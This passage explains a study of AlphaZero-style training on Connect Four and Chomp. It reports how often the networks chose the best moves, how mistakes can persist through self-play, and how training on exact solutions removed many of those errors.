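In most Go positions, nobody knows for certain which move is best, so researchers have to rely on attackers to expose mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used Connect Four and Chomp, two simpler games in which a computer can calculate the right move. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left square loses.

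Kong and colleagues point out that errors in an AlphaZero-style network affect the searches that produce the next training games, and so can affect what the next version learns. An inherited mistake would be passed on this way. After ordinary training, the program chose one of the best moves 78.5% of the time in Connect Four, but it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 test games. On average, the first mistake came within the first two moves. In Chomp on a 10-by-11 board, it chose correctly 47.4% of the time and got the opening move wrong in every game.

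The opening comes up in every practice game, so a lack of experience can't explain these mistakes, though it might explain KataGo's trouble with rings. The program did much better on square Chomp boards, where it chose a winning move whenever one existed in the games the researchers examined. So the training method could produce perfect play in an easier version of the game, but not in the harder one.

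The researchers then also used the calculated answers to guide training directly. The program played all 60 test games perfectly on the 10-by-11 Chomp board. In Connect Four, its share of best moves rose to 84.9% and its first mistake came later, but it still played no perfect games. Correct answers from outside the loop therefore removed many mistakes that search and game results had left. Christiano's method is meant for questions where developers don't have such answers.

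Kong and colleagues tested only the final networks, so their results don't show whether a particular mistake lasted from one version to the next. They also counted ordinary errors and did not train an opponent to exploit them. When they tested the programs on positions reached by random moves, the Chomp program that had played 60 perfect games chose correctly in only 29 of 35. An opponent who could steer the game towards the other six would have a chance to exploit its mistakes.
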